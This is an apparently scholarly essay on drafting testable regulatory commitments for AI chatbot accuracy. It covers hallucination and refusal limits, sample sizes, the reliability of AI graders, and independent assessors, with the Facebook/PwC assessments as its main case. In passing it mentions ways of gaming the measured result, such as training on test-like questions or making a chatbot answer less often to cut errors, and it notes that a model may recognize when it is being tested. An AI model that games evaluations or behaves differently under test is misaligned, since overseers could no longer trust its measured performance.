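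A promise should set fixed test dates so that the company can't test only when it expects good results. It should also require stored copies of the model, the questions and the graded answers, because nobody can resolve a dispute about last year's version without them. The text should state what happens if the company misses a target, since the LabMD court objected to judges inventing new requirements at a contempt hearing. Rite Aid's settlement does this by requiring the company to stop using any system whose risks it can't control. But the parties could still argue about whether a risk is under control, and an error limit would have made that easier to decide.

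### Outcome clauses and process clauses

An outcome clause lets the company find its own method. In one method that Kalai and colleagues tested, the model answers a question twice, compares its two answers, and declines to reply if they are inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four of the leading models they tried. An official drafting a list of required techniques might not have thought of it. If the official had required it, the company might have had to keep running its model three times for every question even after someone found a method that needed less computation.

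Under an outcome clause, a company can improve the measured result without improving the product, by training the model on questions like those in the test or making the chatbot answer less often.

Process clauses are easier to document, and since LabMD the FTC has mostly kept to them, while specifying the process in more detail. But a company can do all the required work and still have the problem the work was meant to prevent. LabMD had a compliance program, staff training, firewalls, security inspections and a rule against unauthorized software, yet LimeWire remained on the billing manager's computer for about three years.

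DeepSeek had until mid-March 2026 to carry out its Italian commitments, including the work on hallucinations. On 24 April it released two new models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, which nearly always gave an answer on the AA-Omniscience benchmark even when they didn't have the right one. *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports hallucination rates of 94 and 96 percent, higher than that of the previous model, V3.2.

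DeepSeek may still have done everything on its list. V4 Pro knew more than V3.2, which can push this rate up, and its overall benchmark score improved by 11 points. The benchmark also measures recall, so its scores wouldn't reflect any benefit from better web search. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the July version of V4 Flash lowered that model's rate from 96 to 84 percent while its accuracy stayed at 37 percent. By these figures, wrong answers fell from about 60 to about 53 percent of all questions. DeepSeek could evidently make its model guess less, but its compliance with the Italian settlement didn't depend on whether it did.

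For errors common enough to count, a promise should therefore rely mainly on an outcome limit, supported by process duties that produce evidence, such as keeping records and running tests. Process clauses suit harms that are too rare to measure or too serious to wait for. For example, a regulator worried that a chatbot might help someone make a poison would reasonably ask for specific safeguards before release.

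### Why a limit on errors needs a limit on refusals

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace this kind of error partly to the first stage of training. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that after this stage the model will invent answers to at least a fifth of questions about birthdays.

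Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers choose models by their scores on these tests, which favors models that guess.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above a threshold t, a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

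p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points. At 90 percent it costs nine. When the researchers later applied these two penalties to four leading models, with the rules stated in each question, all four scored below zero. They would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

A company facing a heavy fine for errors could come to the same conclusion, and one model already behaves almost this way. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 1 percent, and would easily meet a 2 percent limit on false answers. It achieves this by declining the vast majority of questions (Artificial Analysis, *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model*, 2026).

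Combining right and wrong answers in one score doesn't solve the problem. The AA-Omniscience Index runs from -100 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. MiniCPM5-1B scores -1, which together with its low hallucination rate implies that it got almost nothing right. V4 Pro scores -10, although its figures imply that it answered about 43 percent of the questions correctly. A regulator relying on the index would prefer MiniCPM5-1B, even though it rarely answers. Separate limits on errors and refusals avoid this.

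The limit on refusals shouldn't discourage sensible caution, however. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model declined to answer about half the questions, but the share of all questions it answered correctly was only 2 percentage points lower than the first model's. Most of the answers it withheld would probably have been wrong, so a flat cap on refusals would have penalized a large improvement.

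A better rule counts refusals only on questions that the chatbot should be able to answer. The test could follow the design of AbstentionBench, whose datasets each include both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that this mix prevents a model from doing well by declining everything. The rule would count unnecessary refusals like those in a small experiment reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026). When instructed to abstain if evidence was missing, two older OpenAI models stopped hallucinating entirely on a 50-question test, but they also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

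Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for weighing one against the other. So the regulator and the company have to choose both limits themselves and be able to defend them.

### DeepSeek's promise, rewritten

DeepSeek's original text lists its training methods and says they produce "a significant reduction" in the hallucination rate. "Significant" has the same weakness as "reasonable". A testable version, with invented figures, might read as follows:

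1. A false answer is one that contradicts the reference works in Annex A on any point of fact, or that describes a law, court ruling or publication that does not exist. A hedge does not excuse it. If a question omits something that changes the answer, the chatbot may ask for it or state an assumption. Annex B contains 60 graded examples, half of them borderline.
2. The promise covers every model and mode that DeepSeek offers to users in Italy on its website and app, with search on and off, including future versions.
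3. For each test, an independent tester writes new questions in Italian about medicine, law and money, in the everyday language of users. Four in five have an answer in the reference works. The rest do not, and the chatbot should decline them. DeepSeek does not see the questions beforehand.
4. Two qualified people grade each answer without knowing which version wrote it. A third settles disagreements.
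5. The baseline is the version in use on the day of the decision. DeepSeek keeps it in working order, and the tester puts the same questions to it and to the current version.
6. Within 12 months, the current version must give no more than half as many false answers as the baseline version in each of the three subjects. It may decline at most 2 percentage points more of the answerable questions.
7. The tester repeats the test every year and after every major update.
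8. DeepSeek keeps a copy of each version, with its instructions, settings and dates of use. The tester keeps the questions, answers and grades. Both keep them for five years.
9. If a version misses either limit, DeepSeek has 60 days to correct it and pass a new test. After that, each day without a pass is a separate breach, and the authority may require DeepSeek to withdraw the version.

Suppose a test includes 1,000 answerable questions, and the baseline version gives 120 false answers, declines 40 questions and gets 840 right. The current version may then give at most 60 false answers and decline at most 60 questions, so it has to get at least 880 right. Without the limit on refusals, DeepSeek could meet the clause without improving the model. If the baseline version declined a random half of the 960 questions it had attempted, its false answers would fall to about 60 and its right answers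 to about 420.

Experts could still disagree about whether the chatbot misdescribed a particular court ruling. But they would be arguing about individual answers, and a named person would settle those disputes. A few disputed grades would matter only if the result was close to the limit.

A weakness of the clause is that halving the error rate is easier for a company that starts with a bad model than for one that starts with a good one. Setting the same maximum error rate for every company would be fairer, but the authority would first have to work out what rate was achievable.

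### Do precise limits hold companies back?

The objection that precise limits stop companies from improving their technology applies more to process clauses. If the Italian settlement had required DeepSeek to keep using the reward model it described in 2025, DeepSeek would have needed permission to replace it with something better. The rewritten clause doesn't mention reward models, so DeepSeek could make that change without permission.

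But a measurement can go out of date. When the AA-Omniscience Index appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026 the best score was 44, according to Artificial Analysis. A limit that looked ambitious at launch would have been easy to meet ten months later. The test has changed too, and Artificial Analysis now lists a version 1.1 with a "Net Score". A clause that relies on a public benchmark should specify the version and what happens when the owner replaces it.

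The other objection is that a company will do just enough to pass. If the clause required DeepSeek to cut its false answers by 50 percent, the company would have no legal reason to cut them by 60. But vague wording wouldn't produce more effort, because a company that promised "reasonable" accuracy can also stop at the least it thinks it can defend. If the regulator set the limit at a level it considers acceptable, a company that only just meets it has delivered what it promised.

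A regulator that expects rapid progress can write a limit into the clause that tightens over time, as Meta's ceilings for age checks do. The parties should fix the steps in advance. If the limit instead followed the company's own best result, an unusually good year would lead to a stricter limit the next, which would give the company a reason to improve less than it could.

Review dates are more flexible. The parties could review the results after 12 months and agree on a new limit. The clause should keep the old limit in force until they do, or the company could gain by stalling. They can also sign first and negotiate the numbers later, as Meta and the Justice Department did with housing ads. That gives them time to learn what the system can achieve, but it weakens the regulator's position because the company already has its settlement. A default limit that takes effect if the talks fail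 would give the company a reason to finish them.

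## How much testing does it take to show that a limit is met?

To show that a chatbot fails no more than once in 1,000 answers, a monitor needs about 3,000 tests without a single failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700. These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes, that the monitor runs the set of tests only once, and that the questions resemble what users ask.

Suppose the developer of the medicines chatbot signs a clause with three parts. At most 2 percent of the chatbot's answers to dose questions may state a false dose. At most 1 in 1,000 may state a dangerous dose, meaning more than twice the maximum in a named reference work. No update may make false doses more common.

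### Showing that a failure is rare

If each answer has a chance p of stating a dangerous dose, the chance that none of n independent answers does so is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 percent at 2,995 answers. A monitor who sees no dangerous dose in 3,000 answers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95 percent upper bound after n clean tests is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

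A chatbot that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a dangerous dose. To have a 95 percent chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 58,000. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. Four failures in 10,000 answers also put the upper bound below 1 in 1,000, and if up to four failures were allowed, the chatbot with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass about 44 percent of the time.

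Very large tests are practical when software can mark the answers, but not when pharmacists have to check each answer about a dose. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models on up to a million variations of school mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.3 per million, at a stricter confidence level than 95 percent.

A chatbot that meets the limit can still do a lot of harm if many people use it. If it gets a million dose questions a month and answers 1 in 1,000 of them dangerously, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a month. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a small test can miss failures that appear in use, even when the mix of questions is the same, because users ask so many more questions.

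The clause also covers only the failures its drafters thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next output will show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. It builds on a classic estimate that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 3,000 answers revealed six kinds of failure once each, such as recommending a dangerous drug combination, the chance of a new kind in the next answer would be about 0.2 percent. The paper's method turns this estimate into an upper bound that testers can check after every output, so they can stop when it is low enough.

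### Telling two versions apart

Suppose the old version states a false dose in 1 percent of answers and an update raises this to 2 percent. The monitor has to choose two error rates before testing. A significance level of 5 percent means a 5 percent chance of announcing a change when there is none. Power of 80 percent means an 80 percent chance of noticing the change if it is real. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

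n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives about 2,300. Smaller changes need far more. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 7,700 answers from each version. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation.

Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the work, because only questions on which one version is right and the other wrong show a difference. If the update introduces errors on 1.2 percent of questions and fixes errors on 0.2 percent, about 1,100 questions are enough. Pharmacists also don't need to compare the versions when both give the same dose.

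### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A monitor who can't afford thousands of expert readings will probably use an AI model as the grader. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of false doses it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

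true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 2 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1 percent. At that rate, about 112 of every 10,000 answers contain a false dose. The grader catches 101 of these and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,888 acceptable answers, so about half of its 200 flags are mistakes.

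The result depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the same 2 percent would imply no false doses. If it were 1, the true rate would be 2.2 percent, and the developer would be in breach. The monitor therefore needs experts to label a sample of answers to measure how often the grader is wrong.

Experts have to check the AI's marks on a large sample of acceptable answers. Suppose the AI grades 3,000 answers and experts have checked its marks on 1,000 acceptable answers and 200 false ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 1.1 percent runs from about 0.2 to 2.0 percent. With only 200 acceptable answers, it runs from zero to about 2.8 percent. Uncertainty about the AI's sensitivity adds almost nothing to the interval's width, because there are few false doses to miss.

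Experts who graded 1,000 of the chatbot's answers would get a narrower interval, roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected AI grader has its greatest advantage over people when about half the answers are right, far from a 2 percent limit. For this clause, the AI is more useful for sorting answers. Pharmacists could check every answer it flags, about 60 in 3,000, and a random sample of the rest. If a sample of 600 unflagged answers contained no false dose, the rule of three would put the error rate among all unflagged answers below 0.5 percent.

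### How reliable are AI graders?

Recent AI graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three attorneys and three AI models mark 341 items in answers to legal questions. The chosen model, GPT-5.4, matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4 percent of items, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 percent. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6-Sol matched human labels on 90 to 93 percent of factual answers.

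Like the AbstentionBench judge, these graders are still too inaccurate to enforce a 2 percent limit. In the legal study, GPT-5.4 passed about one in six of the items that the attorneys had failed and failed about one in ten of those they had passed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a higher specificity for GPT-5.4, 0.968, on the simpler task of deciding whether two reviewers' comments were similar. That is still too low for the clause. It is also based on only 94 cases, three of which GPT-5.4 got wrong, and a sample that small can't establish specificity to within a percentage point.

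Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy when violations are rare. If 1.1 percent of answers were violations, a grader that passed every answer would agree with the experts 98.9 percent of the time and catch no violations. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI graders and found that 85 percent agreement on one popular benchmark amounted to only about 0.48 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On questions with objectively correct answers, the graders' agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5 to 96.4 percent. Two graders were highly consistent when they repeated a judgment but strongly favored answers based on the order they saw them in, so getting the same marks again doesn't show that the marks are right.

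Graders also differ in the direction of their mistakes. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, found that several graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, one by about 14 to 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit material such as violence. Advice about medicines is probably closer to advice in regulated fields than to explicit material.

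An update to the chatbot can change the grader's accuracy even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the new version writes longer answers, which the grader misreads more often, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.98. The share of false doses is still 1.1 percent, but a monitor using the old correction would calculate 2.2 percent and report that errors had doubled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case on biology questions, where using the same correction for two models led to high confidence that the worse one was better. The monitor therefore needs new expert labels after each major update.

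### Testing again and again

If the developer releases 20 updates that change nothing, and the monitor tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The developer could then reasonably dismiss a single alarm as bad luck, even if it was real. One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 20 tests, giving each 0.25 percent. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent then takes about 4,400 answers from each version instead of 2,300. The parties also have to guess at the start how many updates there will be.

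The same problem arises within a single test if the monitor checks the count after every hundred answers and stops as soon as the count looks bad. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) instead uses a sequential test, which works like a series of bets and lets the monitor check as often as it likes.

The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the chatbot is exceeding the 2 percent limit. Each false dose doubles the stake, and each acceptable answer shrinks it by about 2 percent. If the true rate is exactly 2 percent, the bet is fair, meaning the stake stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many answers the monitor checks. The monitor can therefore declare a breach when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk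 of a false accusation. If the true rate were 4 percent, the stake would take about 400 answers on average to reach 20.

To cover 20 updates, the monitor can start each update's test with a twentieth of the stake and still require that amount to grow to 20. This keeps the risk of any false accusation across all 20 updates at or below 5 percent. Catching a 4 percent rate then takes about 800 answers.

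Zhou and colleagues run four such bets together to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within an agreed tolerance. An AI grader helps choose which answers people should label. One common method mostly selects the answers the grader is unsure about. In the experiments, this method needed more labels as the grader became more accurate, because it seldom checked the confident verdicts and so had to allow for the possibility that some were badly wrong.

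### Which questions to ask

All these numbers assume that each question adds new information. Suppose the monitor writes 300 questions about doses and rewords each one ten ways to reach 3,000. If the chatbot gets one version of a question right, it will probably get the others right too. The standard adjustment, given in *GYROval* (2026), divides the number of prompts by

1 + correlation × (group size − 1)

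With a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5, so the 3,000 prompts are worth about 545 independent ones. A clean result would put the upper bound at about 1 in 180, far above the 1 in 1,000 that the clause requires. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating uncertainty by group for this reason. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

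A test can also measure a model's accuracy on its own questions precisely but leave its accuracy on other questions uncertain. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The monitor needs the estimate for the wider population because the clause is about what users receive.

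Users' questions also change over time. Suppose the chatbot states a false dose in 1 percent of answers about adults and 6 percent of answers about children. If a tenth of the questions concern children, the overall rate is 1.5 percent. If that share grows to three tenths, the overall rate rises to 2.5 percent and the developer is in breach without having changed anything. The clause should specify whether the test follows the current mix of questions or keeps the original one. Separate limits for adults and children would avoid much of the problem.

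The best source of realistic questions is what people have already asked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes giving a new model the contexts of real conversations to see how it responds. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data. Realistic conversations may also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested.

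An outside monitor may have only public conversations to work with. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection, to predict rates of misbehavior, 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. That is impressive for behaviors whose rates differ by a factor of 10,000, but if the prediction is 2 percent, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 22 percent. Public conversations therefore can't show whether the developer has met this limit.

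Long conversations need their own tests. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of stating a false dose, and the errors are independent, a conversation with 20 answers has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one false dose. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the chatbot may repeat an early mistake or build on it.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests of single steps can reveal little about a sequence. In one example, an AI agent fails all ten tests at each of the four stages of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same limit for only 10 attempts. A chatbot user who asks follow-up questions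 also keeps what the earlier answers provided, so the monitor should sample whole conversations, and the clause should state whether the limit applies to answers or to conversations.

### Who bears the uncertainty?

Suppose experts grade 3,000 independent answers and make no mistakes. The 2 percent limit corresponds to 60 false doses. If they find 47 or fewer, the developer can show at the 5 percent level that the true rate is below the limit. The regulator needs at least 74 to show, at the same level, that the rate is above it. A count from 48 to 73 shows neither, so the outcome depends on whether the developer has to prove compliance or the regulator has to prove a violation.

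| Rule | Most false doses allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% fails | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 2.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove compliance | 47 | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| The count alone decides | 60 | 1% | 4% |
| Regulator must prove a breach | 73 | Under 0.1% | 44% |

A small test benefits the developer if the regulator has to prove a breach, because the regulator would need to find at least 11 false doses in 300 answers, a rate of 3.7 percent. If the developer has to prove compliance instead, it could have no more than one false dose in 300 answers, so it would have good reason to pay for a larger test.

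Drug regulation often puts this burden on the company. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that had to satisfy regulators. Its planners chose 1,250 patients partly because, if none had liver problems, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected some cases, so they added comparison groups. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance also applies the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, so a company can't take their absence as proof of zero risk.

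However, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the cautious 95 percent upper bound in later decisions can backfire, and that it is better to use everything known about the risk. A chatbot that passes 300 tests without a failure has an upper bound of 1 percent, ten times that of a chatbot that passes 3,000, but it may be just as safe. A regulator that withdrew it on that basis might send patients to a worse source. This advice suits a decision about whether to withdraw a product, but it suits a pass mark less well because the developer and the regulator would start with different views of the risk.

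For the 2 percent limit, judging compliance by the count is a sensible compromise, as long as the clause fixes the size of the test. The rewritten DeepSeek clause works this way. For dangerous doses, the developer should have to prove compliance, because a wrong pass could lead to deaths.

The parties could also agree to use a sequential test, which continues while the result is unclear. With 30,000 answers, the inconclusive range would shrink to roughly 1.9 to 2.1 percent. If the chatbot's true rate were almost exactly 2 percent, the result could stay unclear indefinitely, so the clause should set a maximum number of answers and specify who loses if the test reaches it.

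## Who checks, and what are they allowed to see?

An FTC order required Facebook to hire an outside firm, called an assessor, to review its privacy program. In 2017 the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had improperly obtained information about millions of its users.

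The sample sizes calculated for the medicines chatbot assume that the monitor can question the right version and see all its answers. Real monitors may have much less access. What they can prove depends on who selects and pays them, what they may inspect, who reads their reports, and what happens after an unfavorable one.

Under the cheapest arrangement, the company reports on itself, as DeepSeek does to the Italian authority. Unless the authority tests DeepSeek's models itself, it has only the company's account of their hallucinations.

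### Facebook's first assessor

Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011, and the order became final in 2012. Facebook had to set up a privacy program and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years. It hired PwC, which cleared the program three times, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

The third assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group, obtained a redacted copy through a records request. EPIC (2018) quotes PwC's finding that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", and points out that Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the data of 87 million users. Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* reports that it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the leak. Either PwC's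 methods were too weak to find the leak, or PwC knew about it and still judged the controls effective.

PwC had noticed a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook gave phone makers access to profile data after a certification process, but showed PwC little evidence that it checked their claims. PwC warned that this made badly implemented privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook responded by changing the control that PwC tested so that it only required phone makers to agree to Facebook's data policy. PwC found no exceptions to the new control in the next two assessments. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that some phone makers could retrieve data about users' friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that the order allowed this because the phone makers were service providers.

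A chatbot developer with the same freedom could replace "two pharmacists review 500 answers" with "two pharmacists have signed the review policy", and its next report would show no failures.

Google's experience was similar. PwC cleared its privacy program in 2012, the year the FTC sued the company for violating an FTC order. The FTC acted because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. In both companies' cases, journalists prompted the FTC's investigation, not the assessor's report.

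### Grading a company against its own description

PwC may have done what the companies hired it to do. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Google and Facebook chose an attestation, a review in which management writes statements about its program and the assessor looks for evidence that supports them. Management also selects the criteria, and both companies used their own checklists instead of the accounting profession's detailed privacy standard.

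Google's checklist had seven points, including a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed these by checking, for example, that Google had published a privacy policy and trained some of its staff. The redacted report covered the whole company, from email to YouTube, in 22 pages.

Gray cites a security expert who compared this kind of certificate to clearing a high-jump bar you designed yourself. Another expert used passwords to explain the difference between an assessment and an audit. An assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak one. For the medicines chatbot, an assessor would confirm that the company has a procedure for reviewing doses, and an auditor would ask the chatbot for doses. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes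 the same distinction between assessments, which use the company's own standard, and audits, which use criteria fixed in advance.

The evidence can also be thin. Under the accounting standards PwC followed, an assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and MLex reports that written policies often provide it. An attestation is especially bad at finding problems the company has overlooked, because management can't make statements about problems it hasn't noticed. Gray observes that most FTC privacy cases arise from such oversights or from inadequate disclosure, and few from deliberate wrongdoing.

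The law professor Chris Hoofnagle concluded in a 2016 article on the assessments of Google and the camera maker TRENDnet that officials and the public often assumed the reports were more rigorous than they were. The article's abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*. A favorable report can also help the company against the regulator. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, one commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. A settlement should therefore state that a favorable report doesn't prevent the regulator from running its own tests.

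### The 2019 order

The FTC's second settlement with Facebook included a $5 billion penalty. According to the FTC, the Commission approved the final terms by three votes to two after a judge entered the order in April 2020.

Facebook still selects its assessor, but a committee of independent board members and an FTC official must both approve the choice. Facebook can't dismiss the assessor without a majority of that committee. The order, which the FTC (2019) filed in court, also changes the work itself:

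- The assessor may not rely "primarily" on statements by management. It has to list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why they are sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts and hand over everything relevant that isn't legally privileged.
- The assessor must look for gaps and weaknesses, not just confirm that a program exists.
- The assessor keeps its working papers for five years and gives them to the FTC within ten days of a request. It can't withhold them as trade secrets.
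- The assessor meets the board committee every quarter, partly without management in the room.

Facebook must also report certain leaks of user data to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming them. The 2012 order had no such requirement, so people had to ask whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica.

If Facebook revises a safeguard in the middle of a two-year period, the assessor has to judge each version for the time it was in effect. This clause would work almost unchanged for AI, where it would prevent a chatbot developer from using this year's model as evidence that last year's complied.

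The word "primarily" lets the assessor rely partly on management's statements, and Facebook still pays the assessor. The order also remains a process commitment, because the assessor examines whether the privacy program works rather than whether the number of privacy violations has stayed under a limit.

### What a critical report led to

The first assessment under the new order was much tougher. The consulting firm Protiviti wrote a 230-page report on the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, reports that Protiviti found the basic structure in place but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook's privacy chief, Protti (2021), says in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the report went to the FTC, the Justice Department and the board's privacy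 committee. Protti presented the report as evidence that the system was working, which is a fair claim about the assessor's part in it.

Outsiders can't judge what was wrong, because Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific weaknesses. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* quotes a passage in which even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed is blacked out. A 2019 Supreme Court decision strengthened companies' position in disputes over confidentiality. Swift explains that the FTC has to accept Facebook's confidentiality claims unless it can prove that Facebook doesn't treat the information as confidential.

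When an outside review is secret, the company can describe it as it likes. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists an outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal among the subjects of those lies. A judge later ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

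The FTC acted on the assessor's findings in May 2023, nearly two years after receiving them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* cites the gaps the assessor identified as a reason to tighten the order. The FTC proposed, among other changes, that Meta get the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy program complied before releasing any new product, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. A similar rule for an AI company would let the assessor hold up a release, not just write a report every two years.

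Meta contests the FTC's power to make the changes. Its lawyer told a federal judge that the court alone has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Parties to a new settlement could avoid this dispute by writing down what happens after a critical report. Gray points to a 2016 order that required the payment company Dwolla to draw up a plan for correcting any problems the audit found and submit it to the regulator for approval.

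### Trustees over algorithms

In Europe, the company usually proposes and pays a monitoring trustee, but the regulator approves the appointment and receives the reports. Trustees first became common in merger cases, where they oversee the sale of assets such as a factory, which is different work from supervising an algorithm.

Amazon's commitments of December 2022 gave a trustee the job of checking compliance. Most shoppers on Amazon buy the "featured offer", the one behind the main purchase button. The European Commission was concerned that the software choosing this offer favored Amazon's own offers and those of sellers who used Amazon's delivery service. Amazon promised that for five years it would treat all sellers equally when ranking offers, and that for seven years it would display a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery.

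Any shopper can see whether a second offer appears, but it is much harder to tell whether the software treats sellers equally, since a rival who loses the button may have had slower delivery. A trustee with access to the software could take several thousand real pairs of offers, swap only the sellers' identities and see whether the winner changes. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any trustee reports on Amazon, so outsiders don't know whether the trustee has tried this. After the public consultation, Amazon added a complaints procedure for sellers and carriers, which gives the trustee a source of evidence that Amazon doesn't control.

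AliExpress' June 2025 commitments gave a trustee a wider set of duties to monitor under the Digital Services Act. AliExpress must detect illegal goods, including medicines and food supplements that sellers advertise through hidden links, as well as handle complaints, make sellers traceable, and be transparent about advertising and recommendations. A trustee can check most of these by placing test listings and reading the platform's records. But finding that AliExpress has a working detection system doesn't show how many illegal medicines get past it. On the day the Commission accepted the commitments, it also issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risks from illegal products. That suggests the Commission did not consider promised procedures enough on that point.

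Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognized that a trustee might need technical help in a case about Google's Chrome browser. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people between websites, and replace them with its own tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. The CMA feared that this would give Google's advertising business an advantage over rivals. In February 2022 it accepted commitments from Google that gave the CMA a role in designing and testing the tools. They also required Google to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could object.

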